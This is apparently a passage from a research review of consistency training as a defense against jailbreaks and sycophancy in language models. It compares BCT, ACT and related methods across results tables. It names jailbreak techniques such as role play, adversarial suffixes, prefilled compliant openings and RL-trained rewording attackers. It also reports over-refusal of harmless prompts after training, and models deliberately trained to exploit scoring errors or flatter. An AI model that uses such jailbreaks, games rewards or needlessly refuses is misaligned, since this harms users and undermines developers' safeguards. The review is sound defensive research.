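The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) when jailbreaks are applied to ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests. It also shows how many of 105 harmless WildJailbreak prompts, written to resemble jailbreaks, each model answered.

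| Model | ASR before | ASR after ACT | ASR after BCT | Harmless answered before | After ACT | After BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% | 95.2% | 93.3% | 92.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% | 93.3% | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% | 98.1% | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 97.1% | 100.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% | 98.1% | 95.2% | 73.1% |

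BCT worked much better than ACT on every model, but after BCT, Gemini refused about a quarter of the harmless prompts, which are written in the style of a jailbreak. Gemini had probably learned in part to refuse because of the wrapping, since every wrapped prompt in the jailbreak training set was harmful. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples would correct this, but they did not test it.

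The test included both familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks, but the reported results combine the two, so they don't show how well the training carried over to new ones. Combining BCT with ACT on Gemini gave about the same result as BCT alone.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* found that random suffixes left a model's refusal signal high, so pairs made with random text would teach the model very little. Building useful pairs requires first finding text that changes the model's decision.

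### Fresh targets

A fixed set of refusals can go out of date if the developer's policy changes or if an older, weaker model wrote them. Consistency training avoids both problems by generating new targets from the current model.

In the sycophancy experiments, training Gemini 2.5 Flash on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered its MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%, while training on fresh answers lowered it only to 89.1%.

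For jailbreaks, the older targets came from the previous generation of Google's models, and fresh targets were not clearly better. MMLU accuracy was 0.5 to 1.6 points higher with fresh targets. But on Gemma 3 4B, old targets reduced the ClearHarm ASR to 3.9%, compared with 33.7% for fresh ones, and Gemini answered more of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts after training on old targets (87.5% against 73.1%). Refusals may go out of date more slowly than answers to factual questions, and the old targets were only one generation old. The main benefit of fresh targets for a developer is probably convenience, since a change of policy doesn't require rewriting the data.

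### Attackers trained against the defense

In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) compared BCT and ACT on five models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained each model on about 100 pairs of prompts, each consisting of a harmful request and a complete rewording of it. The two prompts typically shared only about six tokens at the end, just before the reasoning begins, so ACT matched the activations on those tokens. To preserve ordinary behavior, they added 100 harmless instructions, each paired with an identical copy of itself.

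For every defended model, they then used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker that rewords requests.

| Model | ASR, no defense | ASR, BCT | ASR, ACT | MMLU change, BCT | MMLU change, ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | −2.4 | −7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 30% | 0% | −1.0 | −5.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% | −2.1 | −3.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% | −0.4 | −2.7 |
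| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15.3% | 0% | −2.4 | −5.8 |

Here ACT was at least as robust as BCT on every model, the reverse of the DeepMind result, though it reduced general knowledge more. Shah and colleagues suggest that BCT ties the refusal to a particular line of reasoning, whereas ACT determines it before the reasoning begins. Their pairs and training settings also differed from DeepMind's, so reasoning may not fully explain the reversal. MMLU doesn't measure needless refusals, and the harmless pairs contained no altered prompts, so the model could not learn from them when to take added text into account.

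On Qwen3-8B, the researchers also started the model's output with compliant reasoning and the first sentence of a compliant answer. The ACT model still refused all 82 prompts. A model whose refusal depends on its opening words would usually have continued the answer, so this is strong evidence that training can make refusal depend less on those words. They did not try an opening such as the first item of a list.

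It is less clear whether ACT would stop a style that jailbreaks a model without weakening its refusal signal. Shah and colleagues averaged the change ACT made to each model's states and used the average as a steering direction. On the two Qwen models, adding this direction to the original model caused refusals, and subtracting it from the trained model removed them. On the other three models, the effect was partial. Much of what ACT taught the Qwen models, at least, seems to be a stronger push towards refusal. The researchers did not test attacks that use the model's gradients, and they acknowledge that such attacks might get past the defense.

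### Correcting the model's own answers

BCT trains on answers that the model wrote before training began. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead let the model answer the altered prompt during training and corrected each token. A frozen copy of the original model sees only the plain request and scores the same answer. For token yₜ, the penalty is:

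log P(yₜ | w(x), earlier tokens) − log P₀(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

Suppose the answer starts with "Sure", which has a probability of 0.5 under the model being trained and 0.001 under the frozen copy. The penalty is log 500, or about 6.2, so training makes that opening much less likely. If the answer starts with "I", with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.9, the penalty is about −0.8, so training makes that opening more likely.

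Against attackers trained on each defended model, the ASR for Qwen3-4B fell from 95% to 16.9% with BCT and to 0% with the new method. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 100% to 12.0% with BCT and to 1.2% with the new method. The main text reports lower rates for BCT than the full results do. For gpt-oss-20b, both methods reduced the ASR from 94% to 0%, but BCT also cut the model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 90.6% to 6.8%.

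Describing the new method's degradation as minimal understates it. Qwen3-8B's mathematics score fell from 80.8% to 59.2%. The more relevant test for styles is IFEval, which checks whether a model follows verifiable instructions such as a word limit or a number of bullet points. Qwen3-4B's IFEval score fell from 84.3% to 68.4% with the new method and to 45.3% with BCT, while its mathematics score barely changed. A model that learns to ignore added text may also start to ignore instructions about format. The scores don't distinguish this from more frequent refusals, but either would make the model less useful to users.

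Han and colleagues trained and tested only on role play and similar scenarios, and deliberately left out suffix attacks.

### What carries over to other text

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, by Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), gives the closest look at what such training teaches. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions with a suggestion such as "I believe the answer is B", and compared four methods on the same data: BCT, ACT, one that matches attention patterns, and one that matches rates.

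All four methods reduced the influence of wrong suggestions, but they reduced the influence of correct ones by about as much. Training targets that depended on whether the suggestion was correct didn't solve this, and mostly made the training weaker. The comparison with jailbreaks is loose, because a bare suggestion gives no valid reason to change an answer, and 80% of the suggestions in training were wrong. Still, the result is a warning that a model can learn to discount added text without learning when the text matters.

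The position of the suggestion mattered a lot. All the training suggestions came before the question, and when a suggestion came at the end of the prompt, ACT and attention matching removed less than a tenth of its influence on both models. An adversarial suffix also comes at the end, so training pairs that add text only at the beginning might offer little protection from it. Training BCT with suggestions in four positions made it work at the end too, but halved its benefit at the front on Llama.

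Gupta and colleagues also found weaker protection against new kinds of cue than against the trained one, whereas Chua and colleagues reported broad transfer in their 2024 study. Some of the difference may arise because Chua and colleagues had the models reason before answering, while Gupta and colleagues asked for a letter directly.

Rate matching uses reinforcement learning to make a model choose the suggested answer about as often with the suggestion as without it. It transferred best, and it also comes closest to matching only the decision, because it doesn't prescribe the wording. For jailbreaks, a trainer could match the share of sampled answers that comply and let the style vary. Gupta and colleagues needed 256 samples per question and did not test the method on refusals.

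Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* that BCT trained only on jailbreaks also reduced sycophancy. Of the four methods, only BCT stopped attacks that supply the start of the answer, reducing their added success to 0%. The other three match internal states on the prompt, which are presumably the same whether or not someone has supplied an opening. Those three also made Gemma 3 27B worse at handling repeated rejection by the user.

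No published study seems to have tested consistency training on suffixes that carry only a harmless style. The DeepMind training data included adversarial suffixes, but these were meant to produce harmful answers, and the results don't separate them from other jailbreaks. A request for a list and a role-play prompt both add text to a harmful request, but this similarity is weak evidence that training on one would protect against the other.

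### Pairs that differ in one irrelevant feature

A trainer can also build pairs around a particular feature. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this for the chat template in *DeShortcut-Align*, because reasoning models with ordinary safety training refused less when the template was missing. They trained each model to give the same safe answer with and without access to the template's tokens. They also wrote harmless requests containing the words that most affected refusal, such as a question about how to defend against an attack, when other prompts ask how to carry it out.

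The table shows what each part contributed on a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 trained by reinforcement learning. The template gap is the number of percentage points by which the rate of safe responses to harmful prompts falls when the template is missing. The last column is the refusal rate on three sets of harmless requests.

| Training | Template gap | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
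| None | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| Ordinary safety training | 6.5 | 74.3% |
| With harmless counterparts only | 12.9 | 28.7% |
| With template pairs only | 2.6 | 70.0% |
| With both | 3.6 | 31.0% |

The template pairs reduced the dependence on format and the harmless counterparts reduced needless refusals, but each had little effect on the other problem. This is good evidence that a defense against style-based jailbreaks would need both kinds of data, as in the composting example. Even with both, the model refused 31% of harmless requests, far more than before safety training.

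The full method also reduced the ASR of GCG suffixes, which were not used in training, from 16% to 5%. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show which part of the method was responsible, and GCG suffixes aren't selected for a harmless style.

Numbered points would be harder to handle this way than a template. A trainer can remove a template without changing the request, but asking for numbered steps can add a demand for a procedure that the plain request did not include. *Mood Matters* (2026) describes a similar problem with grammar, in which safety training teaches models to refuse familiar sentence forms. Greater variety in the training data helped considerably, but the paper concludes that no dataset can realistically remove every irrelevant cue.

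### The plain request must already get a refusal

Consistency training teaches a model to treat an altered request like the plain one, so a model that answers a plain harmful request will learn to answer the altered version too. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by keeping only requests that the model refused in plain form.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested consistency training on models they had deliberately made to misbehave. It suppressed some unstable faults, such as exploiting errors in a scoring system, but strengthened more coherent ones, especially sycophancy. They recommend correcting such faults before consistency training and testing the model again afterwards.

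The method is of limited use after harmful fine-tuning because its targets are the model's own answers to plain requests. After Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on numbered points, it answered most plain harmful requests. Training it to respond the same way to altered requests would, even if it worked perfectly, leave the attack success rate on them just as high. A trainer would have to take the targets from the model as it was before fine-tuning, or use refusals from another source.

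Training for consistency before a customer's fine-tuning avoids that problem, but the benefit may fade. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned their models for 125 steps on harmless instructions, the influence of wrong suggestions rose again under every method. The consistency-trained Gemma models lost between 19% and 45% of their improvement. The original Gemma became more suggestible by about the same amount. Consistency training was therefore no more fragile than the model's earlier training, but it didn't protect against the effects of fine-tuning.
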